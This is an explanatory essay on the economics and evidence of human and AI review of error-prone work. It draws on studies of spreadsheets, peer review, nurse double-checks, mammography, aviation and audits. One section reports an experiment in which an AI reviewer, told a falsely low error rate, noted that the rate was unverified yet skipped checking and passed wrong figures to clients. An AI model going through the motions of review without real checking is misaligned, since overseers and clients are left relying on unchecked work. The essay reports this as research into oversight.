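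The Coast Guard treats random search as the lower limit on how well an organised search performs. An aircraft with a perfect sensor, flying evenly spaced parallel tracks, is certain to find a raft in the time a random search takes to reach a 63% chance of finding it. Some checking can be this systematic. If a brief has nine figures, comparing each one with the source should catch every error in them.

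Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the AI's errors look right however long anyone examines them, a checker in Lijo's example lets through findable errors in 0.85% of all drafts and unfindable ones in another p/5, where p is the AI's error rate. The total is 1.65% when p is 4% and 1.25% when p is 2%. In this case a better AI does make the work cleaner, because it makes fewer of the errors that review can't catch.

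The search time k may also change. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", in which people keep their skill by handling cases the AI gets wrong, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. In its model, radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine to preserve their unaided ability. This figure depends on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and would be lower if checking correct output also taught them something. If lost practice doubled k in Lijo's example, the escape rate would double to 1.7%.

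### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, for whom an experimenter can set the true error rate and state a different one. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received briefs with nine figures about three companies, and some briefs had one wrong figure planted. It could look up the companies' accounts one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

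When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. Partial checks would have been of some use, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

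Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs from a batch in which 30% were wrong. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of them. Skipping the check would have been the right decision at a 3% rate, because a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the harm came from not looking. An instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

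The study covers one model, one task and planted errors, and it is not evidence about how people behave. It does show that a false reputation can be enough to make a competent reviewer ineffective. In one case, review was also wasted. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, well above the 67 or so clean briefs that Lijo's instructions required to justify dropping the review. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

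### Who gains from checking

So far the checker has counted the full loss from an escaped error. In practice, much of that loss may fall on someone else, such as the customer whose claim was refused. If the firm in Lijo's example bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost, its break-even rate rises from 0.85% to 10%, and it can sensibly use a fairly bad AI without any check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this could happen across the economy. They expect AI to do work faster than people can verify it, making it rational for each firm to use unverified output while others bear part of the risk. Their argument is theoretical, and they conclude that firms should be liable for more of the harm.

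A firm that wants careful review still has to motivate its employees to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a *human–AI contracting paradox*. As the AI improves, a reviewer is less likely to find anything, so the firm must pay more to make checking carefully worth the effort. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

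Suppose the office pays an examiner a bonus of B dollars for every claim settled correctly. The examiner chooses a catch rate e, and the effort is as unpleasant as losing ae²/2 dollars per claim, where a measures how tiresome checking is. Even an examiner who never looks at the file earns the bonus whenever the AI is right.

1. The examiner's expected gain per claim is B(1 − p + pe) − ae²/2.
2. The gain is greatest when the extra bonus from a little more effort equals its extra cost, so Bp = ae.
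3. To get a catch rate of e, the office must therefore set B = ae/p.

Suppose a is $16 and the office wants a 75% catch rate. A payment of $4.50 would compensate the examiner for the effort, but the bonus must be $12/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The office would pay $300 for every correct claim if the AI gets 4% of claims wrong, and $6,000 if it gets 0.2% wrong. Almost all of this money would go to the examiner for claims the AI had already got right.

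In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if workers care only about expected income and effort, the cost grows in proportion to 1/p under any pay that rises linearly with accuracy. This still holds when pay is based on correct answers in a random sample of the work. For more complicated schemes based only on accuracy, including pay for agreeing with other reviewers, they prove that the cost of employing such workers grows at least with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still has no upper limit.

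*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds the same free-riding in a model of investment projects. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises how much the worker can earn beyond compensation for their effort.

One assumption the theorem relies heavily on is that payments can't be negative, so the firm may withhold a bonus but never fine anyone. If it could fine examiners for errors they miss, careful review in our example would cost it an average of $4.50 per claim ($7.50 in basic pay minus $3 recovered in fines), however good the AI became. But at an error rate of 0.2%, the fine for one missed error would reach $6,000, which few employees could accept, though an outside firm with insurance might.

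The proof for complicated schemes also assumes that one fixed pay rule must work at every error rate. An office that knows the error rate can do better by rewarding long runs of correct work. At an error rate of 0.2%, it could pay about $7,700 for each batch of 500 claims without a single error, at a cost of only about $12 per claim. But someone would have to confirm that all 500 claims were right, and an examiner who caught 75% of the errors would still lose the bonus on more than a fifth of batches. So the paradox doesn't always make careful review impossibly expensive, but the ways around it involve large risks for the worker or a lot of extra checking.

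The theorem leaves out pride, habit and fear of dismissal, which also make people check carefully. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, doubts that professional norms can sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. It lists three things a firm might rationally do instead of paying for vigilance: delay using the AI, use it unchecked and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check. Cachon adds that making inspection faster or easier will help, which agrees with Lijo's result about lowering k.

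### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, *seeded errors*, which an organisation plants to measure or motivate checking. Suppose the office plants errors in a share s of claims and pays a bonus b for each one the examiner corrects. The expected gain per claim is now sbe − ae²/2, which is greatest when e = sb/a, so the best choice of e doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. Because examiners can't tell planted errors from real ones, they have to look for both with the same care.

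If the office plants errors in 2% of claims, it must pay examiners a bonus of $600 for each planted error they correct to get a 75% catch rate. Examiners then earn the bonus on 1.5% of claims, so it costs an average of $9 per claim, whether the AI is wrong 4% of the time or 0.01%. The rate of planted errors has replaced p, and the office can choose it. If the office planted fewer errors, it would have to pay a larger bonus for each one corrected.

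The scheme depends on secrecy, because an examiner who could recognise every planted error would have no financial reason to check anything else. Partial suspicion does less damage, since an examiner's effort on an ordinary claim depends on how likely they think it is to be a test. The office can create tests by altering correct AI outputs, which gives it as many as it wants but may leave recognisable traces. It can also reuse genuine AI mistakes that someone corrected earlier, which look natural but are in limited supply. Because somebody noticed all of these mistakes, they also offer no practice at finding errors in a shared blind spot.

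The office must also know the right answer to each test and, if the examiner misses a planted error, remove it before it affects a customer. And it needs some penalty for false alarms, which the model does not include. Without one, an examiner who can only answer "pay" or "refuse" could collect every bonus by reversing every proposal.

In simulations with survey data, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which items people should label, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. But the simulated workers responded to money much as the theory assumes. Field and laboratory tests are needed to find out whether real reviewers do too.

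### Building quality in

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after World War II, told managers to build quality into the product from the start instead of depending on inspection. Inspection finds a defect only after the firm has paid to make it, and does not by itself prevent the next one.

For parts that a factory did have to inspect, Deming recommended checking all or none under suitable conditions. If inspecting one part costs I and a defective part that gets through costs L, the factory should inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above I/L, and none when it is below. Inspecting half the parts costs an amount halfway between the two, so it is never the cheapest choice. The threshold for Lijo's AI reviewers, 27 minutes divided by 600, follows the same rule, and most of their reviews were consistent with it.

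The rule works when the defect rate is known and stable, nobody can tell in advance which parts are riskier, and an inspection finds every defect. A claims office seldom meets all three conditions. Flood claims may be far riskier than windscreen claims, in which case the office should apply the rule to each kind separately. The error rate can also jump when the AI supplier updates the model or the insurer rewrites a policy. So even where the rule calls for no inspection, the office should keep auditing a sample to check whether the rule still applies.

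Deming's broader advice works best against errors that reviewers can't see. With the misread flood exclusion, for example, the office will gain more by rewriting the clause than by adding another examiner. Prevention can also bring the error rate below break-even, where review costs more than it saves. But that level is hard to reach when the stakes are very high. With a break-even rate of 0.005%, the office would have to reduce the AI's errors to one in 20,000 claims before it could stop checking.

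## How well people catch other people's errors

The 63% catch rate in several of the claims office examples comes from an experiment in which students looked for mistakes in a spreadsheet. Researchers have also measured how well people check software, scientific papers, drug doses and breast X-rays, without any AI involved. People checking alone caught between about 20% and 80% of the errors, depending on the work.

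Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors the checkers missed. Researchers often plant errors so that they know the total. But people may behave differently in a test, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Observers who follow people at work see real errors and real time pressure, but the cases that get a second check may differ from those that don't. An organisation can also compare its error rates before and after it changes its rules. That tests the whole process, provided nothing else changed and staff reported errors equally often in both periods.

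### Spreadsheets and software

People make mistakes at similar rates in many kinds of mental work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual rate at 1% to 5% for simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a line of code. Four large collections of industrial data, covering about 10,000 software inspections, show error rates of 1.9% to 3.7% per line. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets with errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

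Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them, in line with Panko's calculation for a sheet with 100 formulas. Most of the inspectors worked for commercial auditing firms. Companies may hire such firms mainly when they already have doubts, so the share of all spreadsheets with errors could be lower.

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. According to Panko, proofreaders catch about 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people caught an average of 60% of spreadsheet errors. A software inspector working alone catches only 20% to 40% of errors, which is why formal code inspection uses teams of three or more.

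Catch rates for individual errors vary widely around these averages. In one study, experienced developers searched a spreadsheet for 14 errors. Three of the errors had catch rates below 10%, half had rates below 40%, and more than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest. People are especially bad at noticing that something is missing. Another study found that experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than less experienced ones but caught no more errors.

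*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. The students caught 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. If the three members of each group had missed errors independently, at least one of them would have caught 95%, leaving 5% missed. The groups missed 17%, more than three times as many.

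In the meetings, no group found an error that its members had all missed alone, and one group dropped an error that a member had already found. The shortfall must therefore come almost entirely from the individual searches, in which students working separately tended to miss the same errors. The result is about what we would expect if all the students missed the same sixth of the errors and each independently caught three quarters of the rest. The real division was probably less sharp, because grouping helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest.

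Three examiners with this record would together miss 34 of 200 AI errors, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. Panko questioned whether the examiners need to meet. Merging their three separate lists without a meeting would give nearly the same result in less time, though someone would still have to remove the false alarms.

### Scientific papers

Scientific journals ask outside experts to review papers before publication. Their task is more like judging a complicated insurance claim than checking a formula, and the measured catch rates are lower.

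Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers had planted nine major errors in each paper, including a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. On average, reviewers reported 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of the research on such training, Cochrane estimates that it raises the number of errors found per paper from 2.7 to 3.25 out of nine, but has little confidence in that figure.

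An earlier trial by Godlee and colleagues (1998) gave much the same result. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number. One group didn't know they were in a study, and their results did not differ significantly from the others', so knowing about the study probably didn't affect the count much.

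Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected to this kind of count in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers, listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, which they never requested. A reviewer who reports fatal flaws and stops there has done the job, but the study counts most of the errors as missed.

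Greenhalgh's objection is a good one for reviewers who reject a paper, but it can't explain why the other reviewers also report few errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had spotted the biased assignment of patients, compared with less than 40% of the others. So the raw 30% probably understates how often reviewers recognise a bad paper, but many reviewers still miss a serious flaw and don't recommend rejection. The objection also matters less when the reviewer has to repair the work, because an examiner correcting an AI's draft has to find every error that matters, whereas one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper.

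### Drug doses

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on a ward. Johanna Westbrook, a health-systems researcher at Macquarie University, has led two large studies of double-checking.

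In a randomised simulation published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals used both single checks and independent double-checks. They gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and double-checks caught 78%, but double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

All of the gain from double-checking came from nurses with at least five years' experience, whose catch rate rose from 63% to 83%. Less experienced nurses caught 73% of errors with a single check and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could easily be chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests they relaxed when they knew someone else would look. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This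 seems to describe each nurse in a pair, because the pair together did better than a nurse alone, at least when the nurses were experienced.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found an advantage for double-checking in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. On one measure, most pairs in both groups missed a planted error, but 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught it, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single-check. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

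In Westbrook's other study, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on the wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's chart.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did one for only 36 (1%). For 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about the dose before or during the check. The rest got an incomplete check or none.

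The primed checks had no measurable benefit. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except early or late doses. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. These results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether those work.

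Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy left the choice to them. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may be good at judging when they need a second opinion. They were also more likely to ask for one when they weren't multitasking. The researchers adjusted for this, but the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding a colleague. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If that difference held in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time. This estimate is rough, because the older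 study recorded about three errors per 1,000 doses and Westbrook's observers recorded hundreds. Error rates from different hospitals are hardly comparable unless the researchers defined errors the same way and looked equally hard for them.

### Ending the double-check

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan stopped requiring a second nurse to sign off on many high-risk drugs in its paediatric intensive care unit. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) reports that the hospital had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow the rule, with no appreciable effect on errors. Nurses spent an average of 7.5 minutes, and sometimes as long as 32, finding a colleague, and the computer stayed locked until that colleague had signed.

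In the year after the change, the error rate for these drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. A longer analysis, which Westbrook cites, covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. The second check apparently did little good, but the early fall in errors is only weak evidence that it did harm.

Reported errors are a poor measure here. A second nurse may notice an error and report it, so removing that nurse could lower the number of reports without making anyone safer. The counts can also be too small to show whether a change helped. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched to single-checking and recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. Those numbers are consistent with the switch having halved the error rate or doubled it.

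Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. They found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, replied that weak studies of badly performed checks are no reason to abandon checks done well. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (ISMP, 2019) notes that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. Of the good studies, Koyama and colleagues count one as showing a significant reduction and another as showing no association, while ISMP counts both as evidence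 for double-checking. The disputed study is apparently the trial by Douglass and colleagues, in which double-checkers did better but the numbers were small.

ISMP blames much of the failure on hospitals that demand too many double-checks, leaving nurses too little time to do them properly. It recommends independent checks only for a few of the most dangerous drugs and tasks, and advises hospitals to first consider stronger barriers such as barcode scanning.

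The 2026 simulation partly supports ISMP, since independent checks raised the overall catch rate when nurses carried them out. But getting staff to do them is difficult. The Sydney hospital had a detailed written policy, including a flow chart, yet checks there were independent in only 1% of cases. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant performed one of the seven steps in a double-check.

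Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague all hinder double-checking. Reminders, training and barcode-based audits improved adherence in some hospitals, but few studies had evaluated them and the results were inconsistent. Weak implementation therefore seems normal, and a manager who relies on a second check for every case should expect it, though it may be avoidable if only a short list of cases is double-checked. Westbrook and ISMP disagree less than they seem to, since both want far fewer double-checks. Westbrook would let nurses decide when to double-check, while ISMP would keep a few checks mandatory.

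### Effort in pairs

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Konwinski and colleagues cited it as a main reason for dropping double-checks, and argued that a nurse is more likely to make an error when a second nurse will check the work. Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the second person sees and how busy they are.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to search 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in 10% of them. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Neither team member could see the other's marks. Cymek recorded how long all the volunteers looked and how much of each image they uncovered.

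The team members tried as hard as the people who worked alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71% between them. Two independent solo inspectors would find 64%. The pairs found slightly more because the team members did somewhat better individually, though that difference could be chance. If the team members had missed targets independently of each other, their individual catch rates would have given 73% per pair, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

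In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner that was actually a script. The script marked every target correctly for three quarters of the session, then missed all nine in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. After the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 34% of the remaining targets, about the same as the 36% found by people working alone. They also raised far fewer false alarms than the other groups.

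Seeing another person's answers did little damage in this task, but it did a lot in earlier experiments that Cymek reviews. When participants also had two other jobs to do, those who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and caught fewer defects. In a document-checking study, people spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable reviewer, but not after an unreliable one. In another study, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

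Busy people who have learned to trust the previous checker are therefore the most likely to make less effort. Staff on many hospital wards fit that description better than Cymek's volunteers, who had only one task and worked for about an hour. The experiments also had only about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed moderate differences in effort.

### Mammograms

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every set of images. The second reader is there to catch cancers the first missed, though both are looking for cancers rather than for a colleague's mistakes. Some missed cancers come to light before the next screening, so researchers can estimate how many both readers overlooked and calculate catch rates from real work, which the medication studies could not provide.

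*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, found that radiologists reading alone detected 63.9% of cancers on average, and that pairs who discussed their disagreements would have detected 68.6%. The table compares this gain with those in the experiments above.

| Task | One checker | Several checkers | Prediction if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
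| Spreadsheet errors, groups of three students | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Planted drug errors, two nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Hidden letters, two inspectors | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| Cancers on mammograms, two radiologists | 64% | 69% | 87% |

None of these teams came near the 97.5% that the claims office's managers require. The gain from extra checkers also varies a great deal, probably in large part because errors are missed for different reasons. Every hidden letter was visible to anyone who looked in the right place for long enough, so a second search could find one that the first had missed. But some of the cancers may have been too faint for any radiologist to recognise, or absent from the images, and adding readers can't help find those.

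The second reader's expertise also matters. Two of the eight Dutch radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Discussion led the readers to dismiss one cancer that the first reader had suspected.

Mammography also offers some of the best evidence on primed and independent checks in real work. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* covers 87,487 screenings in the south of the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011. The programme alternated monthly between telling the second reader the first reader's decision and withholding it. Independent reading detected 83% of cancers and primed reading 76%. Independent readers also called back 4.4 more women per 1,000 for further tests. The monthly switching makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary before-and-after comparison,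 because gradual changes in equipment or staff would affect both methods about equally.

Extra readers raise more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screenings, the second reader raised the number of cancers detected from 616 to 698 and the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842. That is about six and a half extra false alarms for each additional cancer detected.

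England's screening programme reduces the number of women called back by having experts decide the cases on which the two readers disagree. In a study of more than 805,000 women, reported by Radiology Business, the first reader alone would have called back 4.76% of them, and calling back everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%. After the experts had settled the disagreements, the rate was 4.08%, or about 5,500 fewer women than the first reader alone would have called back.

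The programme still detected more cancers than a single reader would have. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that only the second reader had spotted 627 of the 7,055 detected cancers (8.9%). These tended to be smaller and less aggressive. Some of the women will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them, so the second reader probably prevents less harm than you would expect from the number of extra cancers.

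## How institutions of fallible people keep serious failures rare

Airline pilots make and overlook mistakes much as nurses and radiologists do, yet airlines had only one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). If good procedures explain that record, an office using an imperfect AI might keep serious failures similarly rare.

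### Errors on ordinary flights

In a *line operations safety audit*, a trained observer rides in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and notes what the pilots get wrong and what happens next. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises 4,532 of these observations from 25 airlines. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights and averaged three per flight. The errors ranged from missing a routine callout to entering the wrong altitude in the autopilot.

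About a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an *undesired aircraft state*, such as flying too fast, being off course or being on the wrong taxiway. The other three quarters had no consequence, but not always because crews dealt with them. Crews missed or did nothing about roughly 45% of their errors, so at least a fifth of all errors had no consequence even though nobody acted on them. Crews acted on about 55%, which is not unusually high compared with the catch rates for spreadsheets and drug doses.

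Combining these counts with IATA's accident rate gives a rough idea of where the safety comes from.

| Event | Average per flight | Number for each fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crew error | 3.0 | 17 million |
| Undesired aircraft state | 0.57 | 3.2 million |
| Fatal accident | 0.00000018 | 1 |

These ratios are approximate because the observations date from 2002 to 2006 and come from airlines that chose to take part, and because some accidents have nothing to do with the crew. Still, there is one undesired state for about every five errors but only one fatal accident for about every three million undesired states, so most of the protection comes after the pilots have failed to stop an error.

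Part of the explanation is that many undesired states are mild, such as a wrong anti-icing setting. Aircraft and runways also have safety margins that allow for a lot of imperfect flying. About 5% of the observed flights had an unstable approach, meaning that the plane was outside the limits for speed, height or position as it came in to land. Crews should normally abandon such a landing and try again, but they did so only 5% of the time. If those rates still held, airlines would complete about 1.8 million landings a year from unstable approaches, yet they had 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025.

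People who work with a wide margin can also learn that the rules don't matter. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that flights with more deliberate rule-breaking also had more mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states.

### Cross-checks, time and reporting

Some of the safeguards Merritt and Klinect describe are built into the aircraft, such as the system that warns pilots of nearby planes. Others are procedures, checklists and training. The crew is the last safeguard. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and the two should verify changes to the autopilot together. Crews who monitored well made fewer errors and mismanaged fewer of the errors they made, though this may only be because good crews are better at both monitoring and handling errors.

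In one example, a crew selects the approach to runway 26R instead of 26L, and the cross-check misses the mistake. When the plane starts heading for the wrong runway, the best response is to disconnect the autopilot, fly to 26L by hand and work out the cause later.

Recovery like this needs time. Descent, approach and landing account for about 40% of errors but 55% of those with consequences, so about a third of errors in this phase have consequences, compared with about a fifth in the rest of the flight. The type of error matters even more. Over half of aircraft-handling mistakes have consequences, compared with fewer than one in eight procedural slips.

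Airlines also collect information about errors that did no harm. Several US airlines ask pilots to report what went wrong on a flight, how they dealt with it and what would have helped. Honest reporting depends on trust. Klinect, Murray and colleagues explain in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (2003) that observers record no names or flight numbers, crews can refuse an observer, and the pilots' association must agree to the audit. After more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined because of an observation. Without such protection, pilots would be on their best behaviour and airlines would learn little from the audit about normal flying.

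Continental Airlines ran an audit of this kind in 1996, found problems with its checklists and unclear rules on abandoning a landing, and trained all its pilots in managing errors. When it repeated the audit in 2000, approaches outside the limits had fallen by 70%. The figure comes from the airline's own manager, and there was no comparison airline, but the case illustrates how an audit can lead an airline to change how all its pilots land, even if the auditors correct no individual landing. Calculations based on catch rates leave out this benefit.

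### Checklists and bar codes in hospitals

In *On error management* (2000), the psychologist Helmreich urged medicine to accept that errors are inevitable and collect reliable data on them, as aviation does. The surgical checklist is probably the best-known result of that approach.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. At three points in each operation, the team confirmed aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges and needles. The death rate fell from 1.5% among about 3,700 patients before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among about 4,000 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

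When hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, the results were much weaker. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 afterwards at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, differences that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with up to a 20% reduction in the odds of death, but not with a reduction close to the halving found in the earlier study.

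The eight hospitals had advantages that most of Ontario's did not. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and learned about its own weak points before it started. Half were in poorer countries, where death rates were higher to begin with. The earlier study also had no control group and only compared the same hospitals before and after. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, and surgical teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after. That seems a modest change in practice for such a large fall in deaths, so something besides the checklist may have contributed.

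Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. But a completed form doesn't prove that the team stopped and talked, just as a second nurse's signature doesn't prove an independent check. Later research is also mixed, as *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, indicates. Among the more favourable studies, *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports 62% lower mortality with a checklist adapted for heart surgery.

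Bar-code scanning relies less on people's attention. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer warns the nurse if they don't match the prescription. Eric Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital. Errors other than early or late doses occurred in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. Potentially harmful errors of this kind fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

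A scanner doesn't get tired or skip a check because a colleague may have done it, but people can still bypass it. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues identified 15 ways nurses did this, such as scanning a spare copy of a patient's bar code instead of the wristband. The nurses often had a practical reason, like a damaged code or a failing battery. The scanner also can't detect that a doctor has prescribed the wrong drug. It is very good at one narrow comparison, as the claims office's payment program would be at recalculating sums, but people still have to catch errors of judgement in both cases.

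### What financial audits find

Companies pay outside accountants to examine a sample of their records and give an opinion on their annual accounts. In the United States, a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), then inspects a sample of those audits. A serious deficiency in an audit means the auditors didn't gather enough evidence to support their opinion.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors in 2025 found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected. The regulator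 mostly picks audits it considers risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower.

An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms led a company to correct its published accounts. This is a fair point from an industry body, but companies can only correct mistakes that someone discovers, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to discover them.

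The improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a fall from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that inspectors, or the officials above them, may have become more lenient because the government has replaced most of the regulator's board and cut its budget. The essay describes this explanation as speculative, since the inspection process is confidential. Ernst & Young credits its own fall from 28% to 5% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a falling error count reflects better work or weaker checking.

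External audits also find very little fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. External auditors first detected about 2% of these cases, although 83% of the employers had their accounts audited. Tips exposed 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A typical fraud had gone on for a year before it was detected.

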